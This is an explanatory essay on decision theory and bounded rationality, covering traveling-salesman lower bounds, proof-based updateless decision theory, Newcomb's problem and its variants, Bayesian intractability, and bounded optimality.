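The 2010 commenter's own model was the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of stops. The length of a tour doesn't depend on which program produces it, so neither does the shortest possible length, and one can compare heuristics by how close their tours come to it.

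This works even when nobody knows the shortest tour, because we can compute a lower bound on its length. The usual method assigns each link between two stops a fraction from 0 to 1. The fractions at each stop must add up to 2, for one arrival and one departure. For every group of stops, the fractions on the links leading out of the group must add up to at least 2, which prevents separate loops. Every real tour satisfies these constraints with fractions of only 0 and 1. The shortest fractional solution therefore can't be longer than the shortest tour, and adding more constraints that all tours satisfy can raise the bound.

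The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a 2025 record, the largest traveling salesman problem on a road map that anyone had solved exactly. There are about 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours, too many to check one by one. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun received the table of walking times on December 10, 2024, and within an hour his heuristic program had found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. Some two months later, the lower bound on tour length reached the same number, which proved that this tour was the shortest and that the one from the first hour was 0.09% too long. The whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

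Instances of this size require repeated choices between routines, and the team also relied heavily on the current gap between tour and bound to make them. This is direct evidence for the third premise, since the definition of the best tour helped people both to judge a heuristic and to decide what to try next.

A proven limit on how far a solution is from the best one is useful even if the best one is never identified. The largest instance in the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*, a collection of tours through stars, has more than 1.3 billion stars. Its shortest tour is unknown, but the Waterloo team has found a tour of 4,961,937,077 parsecs and proved that none is shorter than 4,943,597,110 parsecs.

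| Instance | Stops | Most by which the tour could exceed the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, as of June 2003 | 24,978 | 0.008% |
| South Korea, 2025 | 81,998 | 0 |
| Stars, medium catalog | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
| Stars, largest catalog | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

Eurasia Review, which describes the Swedish tour, recommends that practical systems report such a gap along with their answer. Users would then know whether they have the best plan or only the best one found so far.

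Guarantees that cover every instance in advance are much weaker. Suppose distances are *metric*, meaning that a direct link is never longer than a detour. In 1976 Christofides and Serdyukov independently found a fast algorithm whose tour is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. According to the problem page *Metric TSP*, nobody improved on this factor for 45 years, and the best guarantee is now 1.5 minus a constant that Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan proved to be greater than 10^-36. Guaranteeing a factor below 123/122, or about 1.008, is NP-hard.

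The lower bound can also be loose, which can make a good tour look bad. With only the two kinds of rules above, the shortest metric tour can be nearly 4/3 times the bound. The best proven upper limit on this ratio is 1.5 − 2.18 × 10^-34, according to the entry *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*. In *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) call the conjecture that the true worst case is 4/3 one of the most famous in the field, and they work on a special class of instances.

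*Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) even gives an algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest tour without producing a tour. It reads a vanishing fraction of the distances and, with probability at least 2/3, gets within a factor slightly below 2. Without the metric condition, though, guaranteeing even a very loose approximation is NP-hard. So even when the best solution is clearly defined, there may be no reliable way to get near it.

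### Approximating the wrong ideal

Everyone agrees on what counts as success in chess or the traveling salesman problem, but decision theorists disagree about what counts as a good decision. This gives Soares and Fallenstein another reason to define the ideal before looking for heuristics. If a heuristic approximates a faulty decision theory, a closer approximation will reproduce the faults more faithfully.

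A capable agent won't necessarily repair these faults itself, because an agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite its own code fixes only the problems that begin in its future. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with such an agent that is about to be copied and made to play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, because both players will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, the theory recommends against the same rewrite, because it now treats the copy's behavior as independent of the agent's, so cooperating looks like a pure loss.

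They then construct a case where this is expensive. A researcher has the agent's original code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop the virus, and the researcher will release it only after concluding from the code that the agent would pay. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

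An agent that would use this chance to commit never to pay would be safe, because the researcher could predict the commitment from the original code. But causal decision theory treats the prediction as beyond the agent's control. If the virus is coming anyway, the commitment only raises the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the commitment.

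Proof search gives the right answer in a simpler version of the problem, where the agent cannot rewrite itself. The procedure first looks for a proof that some action loses nothing. It finds one for refusing, because the instance that the researcher examines would refuse too, so it refuses.

A defender of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem can object that this researcher, like Newcomb's predictor, rewards irrational people. Even so, the example shows that self-improvement won't settle the dispute, since the agent uses the disputed theory to judge proposed repairs.

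### An optimum that depends on who is choosing

The 2010 commenter had hoped for an abstract description of the best choice, which heuristics could then approximate as they do the shortest tour. Slepnev's definition seemed to rule this out, because the statements that define "what would happen if I did X" mention agent(), the program doing the choosing. If you replace agent() with a faster heuristic, both the statements and the world they describe contain a different program, so it's unclear whether the two agents are aiming at the same optimum.

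Slepnev replied that most of the relevant proofs only involve finding where world() calls the agent and don't depend on how the agent works internally. So one can compare heuristics after all.

Slepnev's reply holds for the original version of Newcomb's problem. Substitution gives a list of payoffs that doesn't mention any agent, and a heuristic that takes both boxes falls 999,000 short of the best one, in the same sense that a tour can be too long. But the commenter answered that proof search has no advantage over substitution in worlds like this, and was more interested in games, where the rest of the world may depend on the agent's source code. Slepnev's reply therefore establishes an independent optimum in the worlds where we least need a theory to define it.

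Slepnev also replied that we can see where world() ends and agent() begins, even though the agent can't. If we couldn't, it would be unclear what a decision problem is. Seeing this boundary lets us put different agent programs into the same world and compare what world() returns.

Nesov's variant, where the predictor runs the disguised copy agent2(), is a good test. Suppose agent() and agent2() both return 1, meaning one box, and we try two simple replacements.

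| Programs we replace | Payoff for "always take one box" | Payoff for "always take both" |
|---|---|---|
| agent() only | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent() and agent2() | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If we replace only agent(), the two-boxing program does best, because the predictor still runs a copy of the old agent. If we also replace the predictor's copy, one-boxing does best. The right comparison depends on whether the predictor is supposed to model whoever is playing. The person who posed the problem may know this, but we can't tell from the code of world().

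Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* argues that if we can consider putting in different agents, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent, which is "most of the work". An agent inside the universe can't observe how the world depends on its choice. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that "what would happen if" questions have no correct answers. They still think there is something to explain, because people easily choose $10 over $5, even when they know in advance that they will.

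The comparison also changes if world() can read the agent's code, because the score can then depend on the code as well as the agent's choices. Suppose a world pays a million to programs shorter than 1,000 characters and nothing to longer ones. Every program has a definite score, but a heuristic that always makes the same choices as the ideal agent can score much better or much worse than the ideal agent. Slepnev excluded such worlds from the start.

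Even when only the action matters, no program gets the best result in every world, because of the "evil" problems described earlier. By contrast, exhaustive search finds the shortest tour for every set of stops. Slepnev's comparison therefore gives us a benchmark for each world, which is enough to judge a heuristic there, but it doesn't give us a single ideal procedure that we could simplify into a heuristic, as Shannon did with perfect chess.

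### Optimality relative to a formal system

In 2011 Slepnev gave a more precise definition of the optimum in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. An action is optimal relative to a formal system S if S proves a utility for every action and this action's utility is the highest. The chicken rule ensures that each action has at most one provable utility, so the ranking is definite and needs no limit on proof length.

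It answers only part of the 2010 objection, because the ranking is about the oracle agent. Suppose we replace that agent with a heuristic that always takes both boxes. Tracing the program's run gives a proof in S that it takes both boxes. Spurious proofs then assign every possible utility to one-boxing, so S no longer ranks the actions. To judge the heuristic, we have to rank the actions for the oracle agent and then see which one the heuristic takes. The comparison is reasonable only if the two programs would get the same outcome whenever they took the same action.

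Worlds where S proves no utility for some action are also a problem. A commenter suggested treating such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the modified agent would work but was uncomfortable calling it optimal. He noted that these worlds often come from games where the players aren't in symmetric positions, as is the case in most real games. A participant in the same discussion thought the theory accounted well enough for "fair" problems but had no account of problems that were even slightly unfair.

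Another commenter proposed giving every agent a small chance of malfunctioning and acting at random, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev wanted something more precise. He answered that the aim at that stage was to define optimization, and that building a good optimizer could come later.

There may be no fully satisfactory definition, or people may build very capable systems before anyone finds one. Soares and Fallenstein discuss having such a system work out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think. But the system would need to make decisions to do this, and its builders would have to trust it to make them well. Soares and Fallenstein therefore expect even this approach to require a better understanding of decision theory than we have.

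### How unbounded analysis goes wrong

People who defend unbounded analysis admit that it has characteristic failures. The most obvious is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes like the one in the whiteboard proof about modal UDT take longer to find.

A definition can also use a symbol for the difficult part without explaining how to calculate it. For example, someone might propose that a chess program should play the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", write this as a function, and write a paper full of formulas about it. The omission becomes obvious when a programmer tries to implement the function. A subtler example is a definition that treats an agent as separate from its environment, then adds a term for "the value of any effects on the agent's own hardware" without saying how to calculate that value.

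Unlimited computing power may also remove what made the problem hard. Suppose we want to know when an agent should trust a successor that it has designed. With no limit on computing power, the agent can simulate the successor exactly and look at the results. But it would have to be larger than the successor to do that, so it could never approve one more powerful than itself. One warning sign of this kind of mistake is that the paper was too easy to write. The recommended response is to say precisely what the solution left out, make it a new requirement, and try again.

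By these standards, proof search defines the agent fairly well. Slepnev's algorithm is a complete program, and a provability oracle has an exact definition even though nobody can build one. Wei Dai's mathematical intuition module was closer to "ideal goodness" when he introduced it, since he left open how it would work. Proof search is weaker in its treatment of world(), which the definition takes as given but a real agent has to write for itself.

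*Embedded Agency* describes an argument between a programmer, who complains that nobody could run an abstract model, and a theorist, who answers that the purpose is to understand something that also matters for programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they add that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too different from what we want to understand. AIXI, for instance, has to be much larger than the environment it learns about, while a real agent is a small part of its environment. Scaling AIXI down therefore doesn't explain how a real agent should reason about a world that contains it.

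### Ideals as limits of practical programs

Some researchers who work on unbounded problems accept only ideals that are limits of bounded algorithms. An ideal may use an operation that needs infinite computing power only if ordinary programs can approximate that operation as closely as you like, given enough time. The operations they accept include finding the maximum of any function and finding a proof of a sentence if one exists.

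Shannon's ideal meets this condition, since searching deeper eventually gives perfect play. Proof search meets it in part. If a proof exists, a search with a large enough length limit L will find it, but unlike the oracle, a bounded search that finds nothing can't rule out a longer proof.

Slepnev's length-limited agents make the ideal choice in Newcomb's problem once the proof-length limit L is large enough, but raising L doesn't always improve their payoff. If the default action is to take one box, raising L enough to admit the proof about two-boxing but not the one about one-boxing makes the agent do worse. Once L admits both proofs, the agent takes one box however large L gets. By contrast, a tour-finding program that remembers its best result never gets worse with more time, so it makes sense to regard each extra hour as progress toward the optimum.

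In a discussion of this condition, one participant thought the whole approach had the wrong starting point. The participant cited the enormous constant in AIXItl's running time and proposed starting with an agent that has a fixed, finite amount of computing power, working out how much certainty the agent should gain from each additional step of computation, and only then letting the computing power go to infinity.

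## Whether an agent with limited time should aim at the ideal

In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev does the opposite of starting from a fixed amount of computing power. He sets aside both modeling people and building efficient algorithms, and asks for the correct decision, "never mind the reasoning cost", as the ideal for practical methods to approximate. This plan relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the cost of reasoning doesn't affect which decision is correct, that an agent that can't reach the ideal can at least get near it, and that the agent will do better for being nearer.

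### An agent that can run its predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows that the agent follows UDT and how much the agent can compute.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes adds 1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't repeat that simulation, but it doesn't need to, because the agent will take both boxes whatever the simulation shows. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. A one-line program that always takes only the opaque box is easy to predict and gets 1,000,000.

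Slepnev published a formal model of this problem in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two similar models, in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are PA and the stronger are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound.

| Case | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent gets |
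|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | long proofs in PA | shorter proofs in ZFC | 1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | shorter proofs in ZFC | long proofs in PA | 1,000 |

In both cases, the agent tries the payoffs from best to worst, as in the 2015 procedure.

An agent that reasons in ZFC can show, without working out the prediction, that the predictor will be right. ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true, so whatever the predictor proves is true. ZFC also proves that the agent's whole run can be written out as a proof in PA, and that this proof falls within the predictor's limit. The box is therefore full exactly when the agent takes one box, so the agent takes one box.

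An agent with only PA can't prove that the predictor's system is sound. But its search is long enough to cover a record of the predictor's whole run, so it can prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays 1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, it proves that two-boxing pays 1,000, finds nothing better, and takes both boxes. The predictor can carry out this argument in ZFC within its limit, so it leaves the box empty.

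A commenter pointed out that an agent with no reason to trust the predictor might be right to take both boxes, but was still worried that the agent proves that one-boxing pays 0 and doesn't prove that it pays 1,000,000. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two cases with oracles instead of length limits, so unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem.

Running time can also affect the payoff directly. In the *limited predictor problem*, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. Suppose N is a random number with 1,000 digits. The predictor's code must contain N in full, which takes about 3,300 bits, and a proof about the world program must include that code. An agent that lists proofs in order of length must go through more than N strings before it reaches such a proof, so it runs out of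 time, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent loses the million. If N has a short definition, such as a few stacked exponents, the proof can be short too, and an agent that reasons about its own running time can finish early enough.

Nesov suggested a similar remedy for Drescher's problem. The agent could decide quickly, using a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. Slepnev liked the idea but didn't know how to make it precise in general.

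### Nine dollars against one

Slepnev also invented a game in which a person plays against an agent that follows UDT and can simulate the person completely. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The person doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which gets it $1, because any other number would get it nothing. Writing 10 would be riskier for the person, because the agent would then get nothing no matter what it wrote. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better predictions can harm an agent in this way. They say the person's ignorance almost works as an "epistemic high ground".

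Nesov replied that the person in the story is equivalent to a rock with "$9" written on it, and that nobody can get more than $1 against such a rock. That is correct for a person who would write 9 against anyone, but the person in the story writes 9 *because* a UDT agent will give in.

Suppose a share q of people would write 5 against an agent known to write 5 every time, while everyone else writes 9 regardless. The stubborn agent averages 5q dollars and the agent that gives in always gets $1, so stubbornness earns more on average if q is above 20%. But stubbornness is also risky, since two players who both insist on 9 get nothing. When the two numbers add up to 10, neither player can gain by changing only their own number. So a rule for finding the best reply isn't enough to determine what an ideal agent should write.

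### Are these problems fair?

Slepnev's original definition covers only worlds whose result depends on what agent() returns, so it excludes Drescher's problem. If two programs both take one box but the predictor can prove this about only one of them, they get different payoffs.

*On Functional Decision Theory* restates the two-boxers' objection that some situations reward irrational people. The objection is convincing for a world that rewards agents for choosing the first option in alphabetical order. Drescher's predictor is less arbitrary, because it rewards one-boxing whenever it can tell that the agent will one-box. Similarly, a lender who can't follow a borrower's reasoning may refuse a loan that the borrower would have repaid.

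Dismissing these problems as unfair and leaving them out of an ideal theory would therefore be a mistake. Much of dealing with other people depends on what they can work out about you, and Slepnev's list of further work includes the question of what you would want other agents to prove about you.

Computing limits can also help both players. When two unlimited players meet in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) discusses a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate. Very small machines can cooperate because the argument for defecting works backward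 from the last round, and a machine with fewer states than rounds can't count to the last round.

### When getting close is as hard as getting there

Even if computing limits don't change the right answer, an agent may be unable to get near it. Some cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, which adjusts its probabilities to the evidence. The exact calculations are often infeasible, and these modelers tended to reply that the brain approximates them. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximating them may be infeasible too.

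Kwisthout and colleagues take as their example the *most probable explanation*. The input is a set of hypotheses, a set of observations, and a network that records how they depend on one another. The output says which hypotheses are true and which are false, choosing the combination that is most probable given the observations. A doctor who is considering 30 diseases, any of which could occur together, has about a billion combinations to compare. Other researchers had already proved that each of these tasks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability:

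- finding the most probable combination
- finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest
- finding a combination with a probability of at least q, for any q between 0 and 1

To see why approximation doesn't help, take a logical formula and give each of its variables an even chance of being true. Then treat "the formula is true" as the observation. Any combination that makes the formula false now has a probability of zero. If the formula can be satisfied at all, an explanation with even a millionth of the highest probability satisfies it. So a fast way to find such an explanation would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability. (The recent algorithms for 3-SAT may make such problems less slow than people assumed, but they don't make approximation any easier than exact solution here.)

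Approximate Bayesian programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs work well only on some inputs, while the models are meant to cover all inputs. They recommend stating which inputs a model is for and then proving that the calculation is feasible on those inputs.

One useful restriction is on *tree width*, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. If each variable is either true or false, a standard method takes roughly n · 2^(w+1) steps for n variables and tree width w. With 100 variables and a tree width of 3, that is about 1,600 steps, compared with about 10^30 possible combinations of values. The answer is exact, so no approximation is needed.

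Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that the related task of computing probabilities in a network also requires limiting how many values each variable can take. Much less is known about which restrictions make approximation feasible when exact calculation isn't.

The meaning of "approximate" also matters. Computer scientists usually mean that the answer's value is close to the best possible value, as Kwisthout (2015) explains. But a diagnosis with a probability of 0.29 may name completely different diseases from the best one, which has a probability of 0.30. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, Levy (2023) calls the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken" on any reasonable understanding of approximation.

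The same remedy works for proof-based decisions. Substitution is exact and fast in worlds without disguised copies of the agent, but in other worlds the agent has no general guarantee of even a nearly correct answer. A designer who says that an agent "approximates the ideal" should therefore say in which worlds and how closely.

### The theory of the second best

When an agent can satisfy only some of the conditions for ideal decision-making, it can be a mistake to satisfy as many as possible. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, it may no longer be desirable to meet the others.

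In a simple model of an efficient economy, every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If a monopoly keeps the price of gas above that level, cutting the price of coal to its cost can make things worse, because people will then burn too much coal and too little gas.

The same thing can happen within one agent. Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 100, but the agent overestimates both figures by 20%. It compares a benefit of 120 with a cost of 108, goes ahead, and gains 10. If someone corrects only its estimates of benefits, it compares 100 with 108, turns the project down, and gains nothing, so removing one of its faults has made it do worse.

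Proof search has this problem too, since an agent that takes one box by default does worse if the only proof it finds is the valid one about two-boxing.

The philosopher Julia Staffel defends approximation against this kind of worry in *Unsettled Thoughts*. According to the review *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel's two main claims are that rationality comes in degrees and that thinkers who can't be ideally rational should try to approximate ideal rationality. The ideal is *coherence*, which requires a person's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. No human meets this standard, since it requires knowing all of logic.

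Suppose you are 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. You would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If you buy both, you pay $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. We can also measure how inaccurate your beliefs are by squaring the difference between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares.

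| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Guaranteed loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Lowering both beliefs equally reduces the guaranteed loss and improves accuracy whatever the weather. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel showed that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some move toward coherence has both benefits. Not every such move does, however. The beliefs in the last row are fully coherent, but if it rains, they are much less accurate than the original beliefs.

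This answers the second-best objection for a particular kind of move, and it does so by measuring what the person gains instead of counting how many conditions they meet. Suppose you know that the chance of rain is 60%. Going from 0.60 and 0.60 to 0.50 and 0.50 makes you coherent, but your belief in rain no longer matches the known chance. The average inaccuracy still falls, from 0.52 to 0.50. (Beliefs of 0.60 and 0.40 would do better still, at 0.48.)

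Konek thinks accuracy is a plausible measure of how well beliefs represent the world, but that Staffel still lacks a measure of how well they guide action. A guaranteed loss from a set of bets matters most if someone actually offers you those bets. You could be nearly coherent and still choose badly in the decisions you face.

When an agent collects proofs, the only addition that is sure to be safe is the intended proof for the best action. The number of the ideal agent's proofs it has found is therefore a poor measure of its progress.

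### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian propose a different aim. They start with *perfect rationality*, the standard on which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Real agents can't meet this standard because computing takes time. Much of the theory of artificial intelligence had used a weaker standard, *calculative rationality*, which requires only that the agent eventually find what would have been the right choice when it began. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move. Slepnev's algorithm is calculatively rational in worlds where the limit L allows the intended proof for the best action.

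An agent might instead choose its computations as carefully as its actions, but that choice takes time too and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore rank whole programs. Let an agent function f be a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. Let p(E) be the probability of environment E, and let U measure how good the resulting history is. The value of f is

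V(f) = the sum over all E of p(E) · U(the history that f produces in E).

A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = the f with the highest V(f), out of all agent functions.

A *bounded-optimal* agent on machine M has the program

l_opt = the l with the highest V(l, M), out of all programs that M can run.

Here V(l, M) is the value of what M actually does when it runs l, including the effect of any delay. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, or about 10^20,000,000. At least one of them must have the best expected results at chess under tournament conditions, and the machine can run it, although nobody knows which program it is.

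An example from the paper shows how the target changes. An agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best procedure it has completed. The third procedure gives the best answers, but it finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. The second procedure is worth 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program built from these procedures does better. If the agent knew the deadline would come at exactly 8 seconds, the third procedure would be best.

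Russell and Subramanian prove results of this kind for several types of deadline and apply them to a simulated machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses. The machine has to finish reading each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also handled less regular arrival times better.

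Suppose that, for this simple class of agents, a learning method finds procedures that are each within ε of the best with the same running time, and estimates the value of each to within δ. The resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. So a smaller error gives a better guarantee here, and the target is a program that the machine can run.

For more complicated agents, they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve and propose a looser version. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. If the deadline is unknown, one can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in turn. If the deadline falls just before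 15 seconds, the 4-second program is the last one completed. The actual deadline is never more than four times the one that the last completed program was designed for, so a machine four times faster makes up for the lost time.

Russell and Subramanian suspect that calculatively rational designs may be bad starting points for bounded-optimal ones. This counts against defining an ideal first, though Shannon's chess program is evidence in favor of doing so.

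### Bounded optimality as a theory of people

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to psychology in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, then lists the strategies the mind could use and what each costs in time and effort. The next step is to find the strategy with the highest value of

expected benefit − expected cost.

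The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and, if the two don't match, revises the assumptions about the problem or the penalties for using time and other resources. For example, one strategy might be worth 0.9 and take 10 seconds, while another is worth 0.7 and takes 3. If each second lowers a strategy's value by 0.05, the first is worth 0.4 after this deduction and the second 0.55, so a person who uses the less accurate strategy is making good use of their time.

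Russell and Subramanian use the same formula for environments where delay reduces utility at a fixed rate, but they know what machine they are designing for. A psychologist has to infer the mind's strategies and the penalty for the time and effort each one takes, partly from the behavior the theory is supposed to explain. With enough freedom in choosing these penalties, a psychologist can make almost any habit look optimal, so the theory is most convincing when there is independent evidence for the penalties. Levy describes the move from Bayesian rationality to rationality under resource constraints as a "retreat".

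### What would happen if the program ran

The ideal is still useful to a designer who aims for bounded optimality. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, every program on machine M produces some agent function, so the best program can't be worth more than the ideal agent function, f_opt. If the designer can find an upper bound on the value of f_opt, the gap between that bound and the current program's value is the most that any improvement in software or hardware could add. Similarly, a lower bound on tour length in the traveling salesman problem limits how much a given tour could be shortened.

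This relies on how they define an environment. The environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action, so it can't contain a predictor that examines the agent's program. To include Newcomb's predictor, we must let the environment take the program as an input. Bounded optimality then gives a clear answer to Drescher's problem, since "always take one box" earns 1,000,000 and the program that simulates the predictor earns 1,000. For a designer who chooses the program before the predictor examines it, bounded optimality is an improvement on proof search.

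The number-writing game is harder. If the opponent is a person who reads the program and replies as well as possible, the best program always writes 9, because the person will then write 1. But if the opponent is also a program, its designer can reason the same way, and both programs will write 9 and earn nothing. Each designer needs to know how the other's choice depends on their own, which is the kind of question decision theory was supposed to answer.

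The definition also assumes that we know what would happen if each program ran. A designer can often find out by running several programs in the same environment and comparing the results. But the results may depend on how the experiment treats copies, as they do with agent2() in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem.

An agent choosing its own next program can't run this experiment on the world it is in. If a predictor has already examined the agent's old code, causal decision theory favors a new program that takes both boxes, and UDT favors one that takes one box. Both theories are compatible with the definition of l_opt, but they can assign different values to V(l, M).
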